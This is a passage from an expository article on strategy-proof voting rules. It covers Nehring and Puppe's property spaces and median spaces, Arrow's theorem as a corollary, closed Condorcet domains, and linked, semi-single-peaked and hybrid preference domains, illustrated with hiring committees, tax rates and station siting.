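The odd-cycle test needs its condition about shortest paths. Suppose again that A and B are relatives, so the committee may hire at most one of them, and that it must hire at least one of A, B and C. The five possible outcomes form a loop, a, ac, c, bc, b, in which each is a neighbour of the next and b is a neighbour of a. Without the condition, the test would predict a local dictator, but a committee of ten can use quotas of 5, 6 and 1 for A, B and C. The condition fails here because all five outcomes lie between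 ac and b, while the shortest path from ac to b passes only through a.

Passing both tests does not guarantee a good rule. If the committee must hire at least one and at most three of four applicants, the network has no odd cycles and all its convex cycles have four points, but the space is still totally blocked.

### From choosing an outcome to combining opinions

Once a strategy-proof rule is written as separate votes on properties, the proofs no longer use preferences. In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe therefore extend the results to groups that combine any kind of yes-or-no judgements. They consider methods in which the group adopts any unanimous view, its judgement on each property depends only on who supports that property, and added support never removes a property. Non-dictatorial methods of this kind exist exactly when the space is not totally blocked.

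Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns methods for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more items, such a method must be dictatorial if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of items using only the voters' rankings of that pair. Every strict ranking of a, b and c has either one or two of the properties "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a". This is the same constraint as hiring one or two of three applicants, so the six rankings form the six-point cycle, and the proof above shows that one voter determines the group's ranking.

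This version assumes that added support never hurts, but Arrow's theorem does not. Without that assumption, total blockedness is not quite enough to force dictatorship. For example, a council that must adopt either exactly one or all three of three measures has a totally blocked space, but it can avoid dictatorship by adopting each measure that an odd number of its three members support. The complete condition, which Kirousis and colleagues attribute to Dokow and Holzman, is that the space must be totally blocked and must not be "affine". A space is affine if it can be described fully by requiring the number of yes answers on certain sets of issues to be odd or even. The number of outcomes in an affine space is a power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. Three items have six strict rankings, so the exception does not arise for them.

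*Arrow's Theorem as a Corollary* (Nehring 2002) derives a form of the theorem for rankings with ties. The properties here are statements such as "a is at least as good as b". Transitivity makes "a is at least as good as b", "b is at least as good as c" and "a is not at least as good as c" a critical family. Families of this type connect all the positive statements with each other, connect all the negative statements with each other, and lead from positive to negative statements. Completeness requires at least one of any two items to be at least as good as the other, which provides the links from negative statements back to positive ones. If the group may leave items unranked, these links disappear and the space is no longer totally blocked.

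Nehring and Puppe caution that this differs slightly from Arrow's theorem. In Nehring's version, whether the group ranks a at least as high as b can depend only on which voters do so. Arrow also lets it depend on which of those voters are indifferent between the two.

A group can also face an impossibility when it must rank all the alternatives, even if it can choose a single one without difficulty. Suppose a town has several possible clinic sites on a road network without loops, and residents have single-peaked preferences over them. An odd number of voters can choose one site by majority votes on which side of each road link it should lie. Nehring and Puppe show that if the voters must rank all the sites under the three conditions above, there must be a local dictator unless the sites lie on a single line. On a network that stays connected when any one site is removed, only full dictatorships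 satisfy the conditions.

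## How fairly a strategy-proof rule can treat voters and alternatives

A rule can avoid dictatorship and still give most voters almost no say, as in the election where one voter decided everything except whether the Republican could win. Nehring and Puppe therefore also asked which property spaces allow rules that treat all voters alike, all alternatives alike, or both.

Their answers depend on medians. A median of three alternatives is an alternative that lies between each pair of them. An alternative x is a median point if x, y and z have a median whatever y and z are. In a median space, every alternative is a median point. For onto, strategy-proof rules on rich domains, the results run from weak demands to strong ones:

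| What the group wants | Exact condition | A case that meets this condition but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that is not a dictatorship | The space is not totally blocked | The Green, the Socialist, the Democrat and the Republican |
| A rule without local dictators, or an anonymous rule for some number of voters | The space is quasi-unblocked | Three questions and two rival programmes |
| An anonymous rule for every number of voters | The space has a median point | Hiring at least one of three applicants |
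| A neutral rule that is not a dictatorship, for three or more voters | The space is a median space | |

### Counting all voters equally

A property is blocked if chains of conditional entailment lead from it to its negation and back. By the Contagion Lemma, the property and its negation then have the same winning coalitions. If the rule is anonymous, meaning that all voters count equally, both sides have the same quota. The two quotas sum to n + 1, where n is the number of voters, so each side needs (n + 1)/2 votes. An anonymous rule must therefore decide a blocked issue by simple majority, which is possible only if n is odd.

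A space is quasi-unblocked if no critical family has more than two blocked members. Nehring and Puppe prove that a space has a strategy-proof rule without local dictators if and only if it is quasi-unblocked, and that the same condition holds for anonymous rules. Suppose a critical family has three blocked members. Entailments within the family connect them, so all three properties and their negations have the same winning coalitions. By the Veto Lemma, some voter can single-handedly secure one of the negations, and therefore also the property itself, which makes her a local dictator.

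If the space is quasi-unblocked, an anonymous rule exists for any odd number of voters. It decides blocked issues by majority. On every other issue, one side needs a single vote and the other needs unanimity. Nehring and Puppe show that the group can choose these sides so that, if a critical family contains a one-vote property, all its other members need unanimity. In each remaining family, at most two members need a majority and the rest need unanimity. Since any two majorities share a voter, the Intersection Property holds in both cases.

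Some spaces allow anonymous rules only for odd numbers. Nehring and Puppe give an example with five issues, which we can present as a council that answers three yes-or-no questions and may also adopt programme P or programme Q, but not both. Without a programme, it can answer the questions in any way. Each programme restricts the answers:

- **With P**, a yes to question 1 requires a yes to question 3, and question 2 needs a yes unless questions 1 and 3 both get one.
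- **With Q**, a yes to question 3 requires a no to the other two questions, and a yes to question 2 requires a yes to question 1.

Under P, "yes to 1" entails "yes to 3", and under Q, "yes to 3" entails "no to 1". Under P, "no to 1" entails "yes to 2", and under Q, "yes to 2" entails "yes to 1". Question 1 is therefore blocked, and so are the other two. With an odd number of members, the only anonymous rule adopts a programme if all members want it and decides the three questions by majority. If all members want P, all their peaks respect its restrictions. Each restriction excludes a pair of answers, and two majorities always share a member, so the majority answers respect the restrictions too. With an even number of members, no anonymous rule exists.

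### Median points and unanimity rules

A unanimity rule has a fixed status quo, which is the outcome whenever at least one voter has it as her peak. On each issue, the status quo's property wins if it gets at least one vote, and the opposing property wins only if it gets all votes. Nehring and Puppe show that such a rule is free of contradictions exactly when the status quo is a median point.

They use a simple test to find median points: x is a median point if and only if no critical family contains two of its properties. Suppose that x has two members, G₁ and G₂, of some critical family. Let y have all the members except G₁, and let z have all the members except G₂. A median of x, y and z would need G₂ (shared by x and y), G₁ (shared by x and z) and all the other members (shared by y and z). No alternative has all of these, so x is not a median point.

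Conversely, suppose that x, y and z have no median. Then no alternative has all the properties that at least two of them share, so some of these properties form a critical family. If x had at most one member of that family, y and z would both have all the others, and one of them would also have any member that x has. That alternative would then have the whole family, which is impossible. So x has at least two members.

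The test also explains the condition on unanimity rules. If the status quo had two properties from the same critical family, two different voters could each secure one of them alone, and these two coalitions would have no common member. When the status quo has at most one property from the family, all the others need unanimity, so the coalitions always have a common member.

For the committee that must hire at least one of A, B and C, the only non-trivial critical family is {A out, B out, C out}. The median points are therefore the outcomes with at most one rejection, which are ab, ac, bc and abc. The other outcomes, a, b and c, have no median together. Everything between a and b lacks C, everything between a and c lacks B, and everything between b and c lacks A, so a median would have to reject all three applicants, which is not allowed. For the same reason, a cannot be the status quo of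 a unanimity rule. If two members had the peaks b and c, A would have no supporters and neither B nor C would have the required two, so the rule would hire no one.

If the committee also cannot hire both A and B because they are relatives, {A in, B in} is another critical family, and only ac and bc pass the test. If the committee must hire one or two of the three applicants, no outcome passes, because each has at least two rejections or at least two hires.

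Nehring and Puppe prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- The space has a median point.
- No property is blocked.
- An anonymous rule exists for every number of voters.
- An anonymous rule exists for some even number of voters.

A median point provides a unanimity rule for any number of voters. As we saw above, no property can be blocked when the number of voters is even. If no property is blocked, the construction in the previous section uses only one-vote and unanimous properties. Each critical family then contains at most one of the one-vote properties, so these properties are compatible and define an alternative, which is a median point.

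With two voters, there are no other anonymous rules. Each issue has quotas of 1 and 2, and the inequality for critical families allows at most one member with a quota of 1. The one-vote properties therefore again define a median point x, and the outcome is the median of x and the two peaks. As in Moulin's theorem, x acts like the vote of a phantom. A hiring committee of two, with the peaks a and c, has four possible rules:

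| Status quo | Votes needed for A, B, C | Outcome for the peaks a and c |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 1, 1, 1 | ac |
| ab | 1, 1, 2 | a |
| ac | 1, 2, 1 | ac |
| bc | 2, 1, 1 | c |

Larger groups usually have other options, such as requiring four of ten votes for each applicant. A unanimity rule rarely appeals to them, because one member can block any change.

### When majority voting works on every issue

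An odd number of voters can decide every property by majority exactly when no critical family has more than two members. This follows from the inequality for quotas. With n ≥ 3 voters, each majority quota is (n + 1)/2, so each member of a critical family contributes (n − 1)/2. Two members contribute n − 1, which is less than n, but three contribute 3(n − 1)/2, which is at least n.

The spaces that meet this condition are exactly the median spaces. If every critical family has two members, no alternative has both, so every alternative passes the test for median points. If some family has three or more members, some alternative has all but one of them. That alternative has at least two members, so it fails the test.

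With three voters, the majority outcome is the median of their peaks. It lies between any two of the peaks, so each voter prefers it to the other two voters' peaks. It therefore wins a pairwise vote against any peak that differs from it. Nehring and Puppe note that, for any odd number of voters, the majority outcome minimises the total distance to the peaks, counted in steps between neighbouring alternatives.

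Outside median spaces, an anonymous rule has to favour one side of some issue considerably. In a critical family with l ≥ 3 members, the numbers n − m(H) sum to less than n, so at least one of them is less than n/l. That member's quota m(H) is therefore more than n(l − 1)/l, which is at least two thirds of the votes. In the hiring problem with nine committee members, the hiring quotas sum to at most 11, so at least one applicant needs no more than three votes to be hired, and rejecting that applicant takes at least seven. If a committee must hire at least one of ten applicants, at least one applicant can be rejected only with more than nine tenths of the votes.

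The constraint can also favour a group of applicants. Nehring and Puppe consider a regulation that requires a committee to hire at least as many women as men. If two women and one man apply, the regulation rules out only one outcome, hiring just the man. If each woman needs w votes, the inequality requires at least 2w − 1 votes for the man. A ten-member committee that requires four votes for each woman must therefore require at least seven for the man. Without the regulation, it could use the same quota for everyone.

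The shape of the space also limits how well a minority can protect a status quo. Nehring and Puppe show that in a median space, a rule can give any alternative this protection. Our five-member club can let any two members keep the fee at 50 by placing its phantoms at 0, 50, 50 and 100. In the hiring problem, no anonymous rule lets any four of the nine members secure the outcome a. Those four would have to be able to reject both B and C, so B and C would each need at least six votes. A needs at least one vote, so the quotas would sum to at least 13, above the limit of 11. But a majority can have this power, because if A needs one vote and B and C need five each, any five members who want only A can secure a.

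### Treating alternatives alike

Under voting by issues, neutrality means that all properties have the same winning coalitions. Nehring and Puppe derive this from a mild version of neutrality, which applies to renamings of the alternatives only when the voters report at most two different orderings.

Nehring and Puppe prove that a neutral, non-dictatorial rule exists exactly when the space is a median space and there are at least three voters. Outside median spaces, some critical family has three members, and if all properties have the same winning coalitions, the Veto Lemma gives one voter complete control. Two voters are too few even in a median space, because when they disagree on an issue one of them has to win, and neutrality means the same voter wins on every issue.

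With an odd number of voters in a median space, majority voting is neutral and anonymous, and no other rule is both. With an even number, no rule is both, because any way of breaking a tie favours one side or one voter. A rule can still be neutral if it gives some voters more weight. For example, a group of four can give its chair two votes and the other members one each, and decide every issue by a majority of the five votes.

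Neutrality combines two demands that a group may value differently:

- **Neutrality within issues** means that yes and no need the same support on each question. A council satisfies it if it gives its members different weights on different questions, perhaps because of their expertise, and decides each question by weighted majority.
- **Neutrality across issues** means that the same two families of winning coalitions apply to every question, although the favoured answer may be yes on one question and no on another. A committee satisfies it if every applicant needs four of ten votes.

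Neutrality within issues is much harder to achieve than neutrality across issues. Nehring and Puppe show that a non-dictatorial rule that is neutral across issues exists if and only if there is a median point, in which case unanimity rules are an example. Neutrality within issues without local dictators requires a median space.

Without that last condition, neutrality within issues is possible in some other spaces. One example is the committee that lets a different member fill each of two independent sets of posts, since yes and no count equally on every issue. This is possible only because the problem splits into unrelated parts. When a problem does not split this way, a strategy-proof rule that is neutral within issues is also neutral across issues.

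Even neutrality across issues can force a committee to treat similar candidates unequally. In the hiring problem with the two relatives, a single vote must be enough to hire C. Neutrality across issues then requires that A and B each need either one vote or all votes. Since their quotas must sum to n + 1, one relative needs a single vote and the other needs unanimity. A nine-member committee can treat the relatives equally, requiring five votes for each, only if it gives up neutrality across issues.

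### Which problems have medians

The best-known positive results all concern median spaces:

| Space | Example | How to find the median of three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Line | A fee | Take the middle one |
| Tree | A clinic on a road network without loops | Find the one point that lies on all three shortest paths between them |
| Cube | Independent yes-or-no questions | Take the majority answer to each question |
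| Product of median spaces | A fee and a clinic site | Take the median of each component |
| Distributive lattice | Policy areas, some of which require others | Include each area that at least two of the three include |

Trees also arise from some domains that are only assumed to be connected. For policy areas, each constraint is that one area requires one other, as defence requires foreign policy, so every critical family has two members. The union and intersection of two admissible sets of areas are then also admissible, so the admissible sets form a distributive lattice.

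Nehring and Puppe describe another large class of median spaces within the product of two lines. If the possible outcomes form a connected region of a grid, and no row or column of the region has a gap, any three outcomes have a median. Meeting times form such a region, so a group can choose the median of its members' preferred start times and the median of their preferred finish times.

Dividing a budget between two projects and a reserve also gives a median space if a further euro in the reserve is always worth the same to a member. With three projects, the space may not be a median space. Suppose there are 20,000 euros to divide in steps of 10,000, and three members each want to fund a different pair of projects. A majority then wants 10,000 euros for each project, but the group cannot afford all three. Of the ten possible divisions, the three that fund two projects are not median points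 and the other seven are, so unanimity rules and other anonymous rules remain available.

Nehring and Puppe also prove that, in a median space, preferences are generalised single-peaked exactly when they satisfy two familiar conditions, separability and convexity. Separability requires a voter to prefer the same side of an issue whenever she compares neighbours that differ on it. Convexity requires that when two alternatives are joined by only one shortest path and a step along it leads to something worse, everything further along is worse still. Convexity implies separability on a tree, while every preference on a cube satisfies convexity. On the six-point cycle, which is not a median space, single-peaked preferences violate convexity because the point opposite a voter's favourite is her worst, so a path through that point gets worse and then better.

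Outside median spaces, only dictatorial or nearly dictatorial rules can be efficient. Savaglio and Vannucci (2022), in *Strategy-Proof Aggregation Rules in Median Semilattices with Applications to Preference Aggregation*, characterise strategy-proof rules for a related class of ordered sets, in which any two elements have a least upper bound but may lack a greatest lower bound. One of these rules, the co-majority rule, is equivalent to a median rule in the tradition of Condorcet and Kemeny when the number of voters is odd.

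### Rankings without majority cycles

Medians also explain when pairwise majority voting produces a consistent ranking. A Condorcet domain is a set of strict rankings such that majority comparisons never form a cycle when every voter's ranking comes from the set. It is closed if the majority ranking of any odd number of such voters also belongs to the set. Puppe and Slinko (2015) show in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* that adding such a majority ranking to the domain never makes a cycle possible, so every Condorcet domain lies within a closed one.

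As with Arrow's theorem, we can treat rankings as alternatives with properties such as "x above y". One ranking is then between two others if it agrees with every comparison they share. A median of three rankings must agree with every comparison that at least two of them share, so it can only be their majority ranking. The rankings abc, bca and cab have no median because their majority comparisons form a cycle.

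The closed Condorcet domains are therefore exactly the sets of rankings that form median spaces. In a closed domain, any three rankings have a majority ranking that belongs to the domain, and this ranking is their median. Conversely, in a median space, majority voting on each property never produces a contradiction, so the result is a ranking in the domain.

Such domains have many strategy-proof rules besides majority voting. Under these rules, the group forms a ranking by voting on each comparison between two alternatives, then chooses the alternative at the top. If every ranking in the domain that has x above y also has z above w, then every coalition that is winning for "x above y" must also be winning for "z above w".

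Suppose that under such a rule a voter gets x by telling the truth but could get y, which she prefers, by lying. When she lies, the group ranks y above x. Her true ranking also puts y above x, so switching from the lie to the truth cannot reduce support for that comparison. The group must then still rank y above x when she tells the truth, which contradicts the choice of x.

This method also works for some domains that Nehring and Puppe's characterisation does not cover. Suppose everyone whose favourite tax rate is the middle one prefers the high rate to the low one. The possible rankings are

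- low ≻ middle ≻ high,
- middle ≻ high ≻ low,
- high ≻ middle ≻ low.

This domain fails the symmetry test for rich single-peaked domains, because the high rate is between the other two for voters whose favourite is the middle rate, but not for those whose favourite is the low rate. It is still a closed Condorcet domain. The second ranking lies between the other two, so the three rankings form a line. The group can therefore choose the median ranking and adopt its top alternative. Puppe and Slinko leave open whether their method gives all the anonymous strategy-proof rules on every closed Condorcet domain.

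They also show that connecting neighbouring rankings produces a median graph, a network in which any three points have exactly one median, and that every finite median graph arises in this way. Gao and Peng (2026), in *Coxeter Condorcet Domains*, extend the first result from rankings to finite Coxeter groups, more general structures built from reflections. They also determine when two closed domains have the same graph. For rankings, if we ignore comparisons on which all rankings agree and count those that always go together as one, the pattern of entailments between comparisons must be the same in both domains. The three tax rankings have the same graph as three fees on a line, so the strategy-proof ways of forming a ranking from votes on comparisons correspond to the strategy-proof ways of choosing a fee.

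## Connected domains with no geometry given in advance

Some domains have good strategy-proof rules although they fit no property space. One example is the domain of three tax rankings in which everyone who favours the middle rate prefers the high rate to the low one. Other research therefore assumes no properties or betweenness, only that small steps link the alternatives or the orderings. It then derives the structure that preferences must have if a good rule exists, such as a line or a tree.

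### Three meanings of "connected"

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (2003) call two alternatives x and y connected if some ordering in the domain ranks x first and y second, and another ranks y first and x second. We call such alternatives linked. Chatterji, Sanver and Sen (2010), in *On Domains that Admit Well-Behaved Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, also require that the two orderings agree from third place down. We call alternatives that meet this requirement too strongly linked. A domain is path-connected if a chain of strong links joins every pair of its alternatives.

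Sato (2013) looked at orderings instead. Two orderings are adjacent if they differ by one swap of two consecutive alternatives. We call a domain swap-connected if such swaps can turn any of its orderings into any other without leaving the domain.

Four small domains show how much these conditions differ. In the table, abcd stands for a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. "Line" contains all orderings that are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, and "thinned line" contains six of them. In "two questions", a council decides on a pool and a library, and preferences are separable; a means both, b only the pool, c neither and d only the library. "Circle" is a domain of Sato's that Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2026) use as an example in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*.

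| Domain | Orderings | Linked pairs | Strongly linked pairs | Groups joined by swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbad, cbda, cdba, dcba | ab, bc, cd | ab, bc, cd | 1 |
| Thinned line | abcd, bacd, bcda, cbad, cdba, dcba | ab, bc, cd | ab, cd | 4 |
| Two questions | abdc, adbc, bacd, bcad, cbda, cdba, dacb, dcab | ab, bc, cd, da | none | 4 |
| Circle | abcd, adcb, badc, bcda, cbad, cdab, dabc, dcba | ab, bc, cd, da | none | 8 |

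If every alternative is the peak of some ordering, a swap-connected domain is also path-connected, because a swap changes the peak only by exchanging the top two alternatives, which leaves the rest in place. A path-connected domain need not be swap-connected. For example, removing the orderings bcad and cbad from the line preserves all three strong links, but no chain of swaps then leads from bacd to bcda.

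Nehring and Puppe's condition R1 requires an ordering with x first and y second whenever x and y are neighbours, so all neighbours are linked. Conversely, linked alternatives in a rich domain are neighbours, because a single-peaked ordering with peak x ranks anything between x and y above y. Chains of neighbours join all the alternatives in a property space, so every rich domain is connected by links. But R1 does not restrict the ranking from third place down, so neighbours need not be strongly linked. For example, b and c are not strongly linked in the thinned line, which is rich and therefore has the same onto, strategy-proof rules as the full line. The two-question domain is also rich and has no strong links.

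The circle has the same links as the two-question domain. On the two-question domain, a council with an odd number of members can decide each question by majority, whereas Sato showed that only dictatorships are strategy-proof and onto on the circle. The links alone therefore do not determine which rules are strategy-proof and onto. Nehring and Puppe's characterisation does not cover the circle. For each peak, the circle has two orderings, which rank the other three alternatives in opposite ways, so no alternative lies between two others. R1 would then require an ordering with a first and c second, and the circle has none.

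### Links that force a dictator

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen call a domain linked if one can list the alternatives so that the first two are linked and each later one is linked to at least two before it. They proved that every onto, strategy-proof rule on such a domain is dictatorial.

Pramanik (2014), in *Further Results on Dictatorial Domains*, proves a more general version. Suppose there are two voters, voter 1 with peak a and voter 2 with peak b, and that a and b are linked. The outcome must be a or b. Otherwise, a voter 1 who ranks a first and b second would report b as her peak and get b by unanimity. Pramanik extends this to all orderings with these peaks. Which of the two wins cannot depend on how the voters rank alternatives below their peaks, because the losing voter would then report an ordering that makes her peak win.

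Let voter 1 win with a against b, and let c be linked to both.

- Voter 1 also wins with c against b. If b won, a voter 1 who ranks c first and a second would report a and get it.
- Voter 1 wins with a against c. If c won, a voter 2 who ranks b first and c second would report c and get c instead of a.

Repeating these steps shows that voter 1 wins with any of the three against any other. Now add an alternative d that is linked to a and b, and suppose the peaks are d for voter 1 and a for voter 2. The outcome is d or a. If it were a, voter 1 would gain by reporting b when she ranks d first and b second, because she wins with b against a. So the outcome is d, and similar steps extend her power to all alternatives. The argument needs the link between d and b, because if everyone with peak d ranked a second, nobody would have this reason to lie. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen also showed that if the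 only rules for two voters are dictatorial, the same is true for larger groups.

Linked domains can be small. With m alternatives, they need at least 2m − 3 links, and each link takes two orderings. For ten alternatives, 34 orderings are enough, compared with 90 if every pair must be linked. These domains need not satisfy R2.

Pramanik found that reversals further down the ranking can replace links. One example is the domain

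abdc, acdb, badc, bcda, cabd, cbad, dabc, dbac.

Nobody ranks d second, so d has no links. But voters with peak a may rank b and d in either order, and voters with peak d may rank a and b in either order. These reversals have the same effect as a link between a and d, so only dictatorships remain. If each of the four alternatives is somebody's peak, no domain with fewer than eight orderings can have this effect, because some alternative would be the peak of only one ordering and all voters with that peak would have the same second choice.

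### One fixed second choice

A domain has the unique seconds property if it contains alternatives x and y such that everyone with peak x ranks y second. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen showed that a non-dictatorial, strategy-proof rule then exists. It uses two designated voters:

- If voter 1's peak is not x, the outcome is her peak.
- If voter 1's peak is x, the outcome is x or y, whichever voter 2 prefers.

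Voter 1 has a reason to lie only if her peak is x and the rule picks y. But no report of hers can make x win when voter 2 prefers y, and she likes every other alternative less than y. Voter 2 can at most choose between two fixed alternatives, and nobody else has any influence. The rule is onto because x wins when both voters favour it. Voter 1 is not a dictator, because y can win when her peak is x. The rule gives the other voters as little say as the rule for the Green, the Socialist, the Democrat and the Republican does.

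In general, a domain can avoid dictatorship without this property. In the two-question domain, for example, every peak has two possible second choices, but majority voting works. Roy and Storcken (2019) found three conditions under which a domain is non-dictatorial exactly when it has unique seconds, a pattern also known as an inseparable top pair. Chatterji and Zeng derive the same equivalence from path-connectedness and a condition they call leaf symmetry. Suppose an alternative x has only one strong link, but voters with peak x may also rank something else second. Leaf symmetry then requires at least one alternative z, not strongly linked to x, such that z can come second to x and x can come second to z. Unlike Roy and Storcken's conditions, path-connectedness and leaf symmetry also allow a weaker form of single-peakedness, discussed next.

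An example by Chatterji and Zeng shows what can happen without path-connectedness. Suppose a town considers three sites in the north and three in the south. Northerners rank the northern sites in any order and put the southern ones below them in a fixed order, while southerners do the same with north and south swapped. A voter's peak therefore never determines her second choice. Suppose the town chooses voter 2's peak if it is in the south, and voter 1's favourite northern site otherwise. This rule is strategy-proof. If voter 2 is a northerner, she can change the outcome only by replacing a northern site with a southern one, which she does not want. Voter 1 decides when both voters are northerners, and voter 2 decides when both are southerners.

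### What an anonymous rule requires

Few groups would adopt a rule that lets voter 2 decide only when voter 1 has one particular peak. Chatterji and colleagues therefore asked which path-connected domains have a rule that treats all voters alike. They found that such a rule exists only if preferences are semi-single-peaked, a weaker form of single-peakedness with one alternative as a threshold.

Take tax rates of 10, 25, 40 and 50 per cent, with 25 as the threshold. An ordering is semi-single-peaked if

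1. between the voter's peak and the threshold, she prefers rates that are nearer her peak; and
2. every other rate is worse for her than the nearest rate on the stretch from her peak to the threshold.

A voter with peak 10 must rank 25 second but may rank 40 and 50 in either order. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that voters may have only vague views about rates beyond such a focal point, apart from considering them all worse than it. A voter with peak 25 may rank the other rates in any order, while one with peak 50 must rank 40 second, 25 third and 10 last. There are 12 semi-single-peaked orderings, including the 8 single-peaked ones. On a tree, the path from the peak to the threshold replaces the stretch of the line between them.

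The theorem assumes that the domain is path-connected and that, for some even number of voters, it has a strategy-proof rule that is onto, anonymous and dependent only on peaks. The domain must then be semi-single-peaked on some tree. Chatterji and colleagues first reduce the proof to the case of two voters by having the voters within each half of the group share an ordering, which is why the number of voters must be even.

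Next, they show that strong links cannot form a loop. Suppose that a, b and c are strongly linked to one another, and write f(a, b) for the outcome when voter 1's peak is a and voter 2's is b. This outcome is a or b, and we can assume it is a. Let voter 2 switch from an ordering with b first and c second to one with c first and b second that is otherwise identical. The same alternatives rank below a in both orderings, so if the switch changed the outcome, voter 2 would gain by reporting one of these orderings when the other was true. So f(a, c) = a. The argument for linked domains gives f(c, b) = c, and switching voter 2 from b to a in the same way gives f(c, a) = c. The outcome therefore changes when the two voters exchange their peaks, which contradicts anonymity. Longer loops lead to the same contradiction, so the network of strong links is a tree. The outcomes for peaks along its paths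 then determine the threshold.

Ordinary links would not be enough for this theorem. Chatterji and colleagues give the example

abdc, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbad, cbda, cdba, dcab.

The links form the line a, b, c, d, but a has no strong link. Two voters can use an anonymous, strategy-proof rule that selects b for the peaks a and b, d for the peaks a and d, and c for all other pairs of different peaks. But no threshold fits this domain. A threshold at a or b would require voters with peak d to rank b above a, and a threshold at c or d would require voters with peak a to rank c above d. The domain meets neither requirement.

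Conversely, every semi-single-peaked domain has an anonymous, strategy-proof rule for any number of voters. On a line, one such rule is Moulin's median with all phantoms at the threshold. On any tree, the rule takes the smallest connected part that contains all the peaks and picks the point in it nearest the threshold. Chatterji and Zeng call this the projection rule.

With the peaks 10 and 50, for example, the tax rate is 25. The voter with peak 10 can raise it to 40 or 50 by reporting that rate, but she prefers 25 to both. Her ranking of 40 against 50 therefore does not matter here, though it would under the ordinary median. If three voters have the peaks 10, 40 and 50, the median is 40, but the voter with peak 10 may prefer 50 and can get it by reporting 50. Allowing more orderings thus leaves fewer strategy-proof rules. Chatterji and Zeng note that if the threshold is not next to an end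 point of the tree, the projection rule is the only anonymous, onto, strategy-proof and peaks-only rule on the full semi-single-peaked domain.

An ordering is single-peaked on a tree exactly when it is semi-single-peaked for every possible threshold. *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) shows that only the thresholds at the tree's end points need checking. If every alternative is a possible peak, a domain is single-peaked on a given tree exactly when the projection rule for each of these thresholds is strategy-proof. On a line, there are two such rules, one selecting the lowest peak and the other the highest.

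To see why, suppose a voter with peak t ranks a above b, although b lies between t and a. Let every other voter have peak b, and choose as the threshold an end point whose path from b passes through a, or a itself if it is an end point. The outcome is b, but she can get a by reporting a as her peak. The proof takes the tree as given but needs no form of connectedness.

### Reading the structure off the rule

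Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness*, do not use strong links. Given an anonymous, onto, strategy-proof rule for two voters that depends only on their peaks, x prevails over y if the rule chooses x when the peaks are x and y. Under the projection rule for tax rates, 40 prevails over 50 because it is nearer the threshold of 25. Neither 10 nor 40 prevails over the other, because the rule chooses 25 when those are the peaks.

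Chatterji and Massó's richness condition is similar to R2, but it defines betweenness using the voting rule. If y prevails over x and z does not lie between them, the condition requires some ordering with peak x to rank y above z, and some ordering with peak y to rank x above z. Under this condition, "prevails over" is a partial order in which any two alternatives have a least upper bound, so the alternatives form a semilattice. The outcome is always the least upper bound of the two peaks.

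If sup(x, y) denotes this bound, strategy-proofness then means that a voter with peak x likes sup(x, y) at least as much as sup(z, y), for all y and z. Chatterji and Massó call such preferences semilattice single-peaked. Their main result, like the one for trees, starts from a rule for an even number of voters, while the converse provides a rule for any number. The main result also covers infinite sets of alternatives, ties below the peak and many decisions on several questions. However, one must already know a rule to check whether the domain is rich enough.

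Nehring and Puppe's approach only partly overlaps with the one based on strong links. The domain of 12 tax orderings fails the symmetry test for a property space, because every voter with peak 50 prefers 40 to 10, but not every voter with peak 10 prefers 40 to 50. The unrestricted domain does fit a property space but is not semi-single-peaked. Separable preferences over several questions also fit one, but they provide no strong links. Where Nehring and Puppe's characterisation applies, it describes all the onto, strategy-proof rules, not only the anonymous ones.

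### A free zone in the middle

Some path-connected domains have non-dictatorial rules but no anonymous rule that depends only on peaks. In Chatterji and Zeng's classification, these domains have a free zone in which single-peakedness fails.

They illustrate this with a railway that runs from one suburb through a city to another. Suppose there are eight stations, numbered 1 to 8, and a metro directly connects all the stations from 3 to 6. The region will build a sports complex at one of the eight. Preferences are hybrid, with the thresholds 3 and 6, if they satisfy two conditions:

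- Among stations 1 to 3, and likewise among stations 6 to 8, a voter prefers a station to any other that lies beyond it on the line from her peak.
- Voters may rank stations 3 to 6 in any order, except that a voter with peak 1 or 2 likes station 3 best among them, and a voter with peak 7 or 8 likes station 6 best.

The election with the Green, the Socialist, the Democrat and the Republican also has a hybrid domain. The first three candidates form the free zone, and only the Republican is outside it. Nehring and Puppe's theory therefore covers some hybrid domains as well.

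The argument for linked domains shows why one voter controls the free zone. It uses only orderings whose peaks are among the linked alternatives, and any two stations from 3 to 6 are linked. With two voters, one of them, say voter 1, therefore gets her peak whenever both peaks are in this zone. Chatterji and Zeng use this to show that no two-voter rule that depends only on peaks can be anonymous. Suppose voter 1's peak is station 1 and voter 2's is station 8. Voter 1 can get station 3 by reporting it, and she prefers it to every station beyond it, so the outcome must be 1, 2 or 3. If the voters exchange their orderings, voter 1 can get station 6, so the outcome must be 6, 7 or 8.

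One rule that limits her power to the free zone is the hybrid rule. Voter 1 gets her peak if it is from 3 to 6. If it is 1 or 2, the outcome is 3 when somebody else has a peak at 3 or beyond, and otherwise the highest peak. The rule for 7 and 8 mirrors this. With three voters, it gives these results:

| Voter 1's peak | Peaks of the other two | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | any | 5 |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
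| 1 | 2 and 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 and 7 | 6 |

Semi-hybrid preferences allow more freedom in the suburbs than hybrid preferences do. If a voter's peak is 1 or 2, her preference only needs to be semi-single-peaked with threshold 3 and to rank station 6 above 7 and 8. The mirror-image conditions apply to peaks 7 and 8. A voter whose peak is in the free zone must rank station 3 above 1 and 2, and station 6 above 7 and 8. She may rank station 1 above station 2, which she could not do with a hybrid preference.

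Chatterji and Zeng's classification covers unidimensional domains, which are path-connected, satisfy leaf symmetry and contain two completely reversed orderings. Every non-dictatorial domain of this kind belongs to one of two classes:

- If it is semi-single-peaked, it has an anonymous, strategy-proof and onto rule that depends only on peaks.
- Otherwise, it is semi-hybrid with a unique second choice for some peak. Every strategy-proof, onto rule that depends only on peaks then has a voter who decides alone whenever all peaks are in the free zone.

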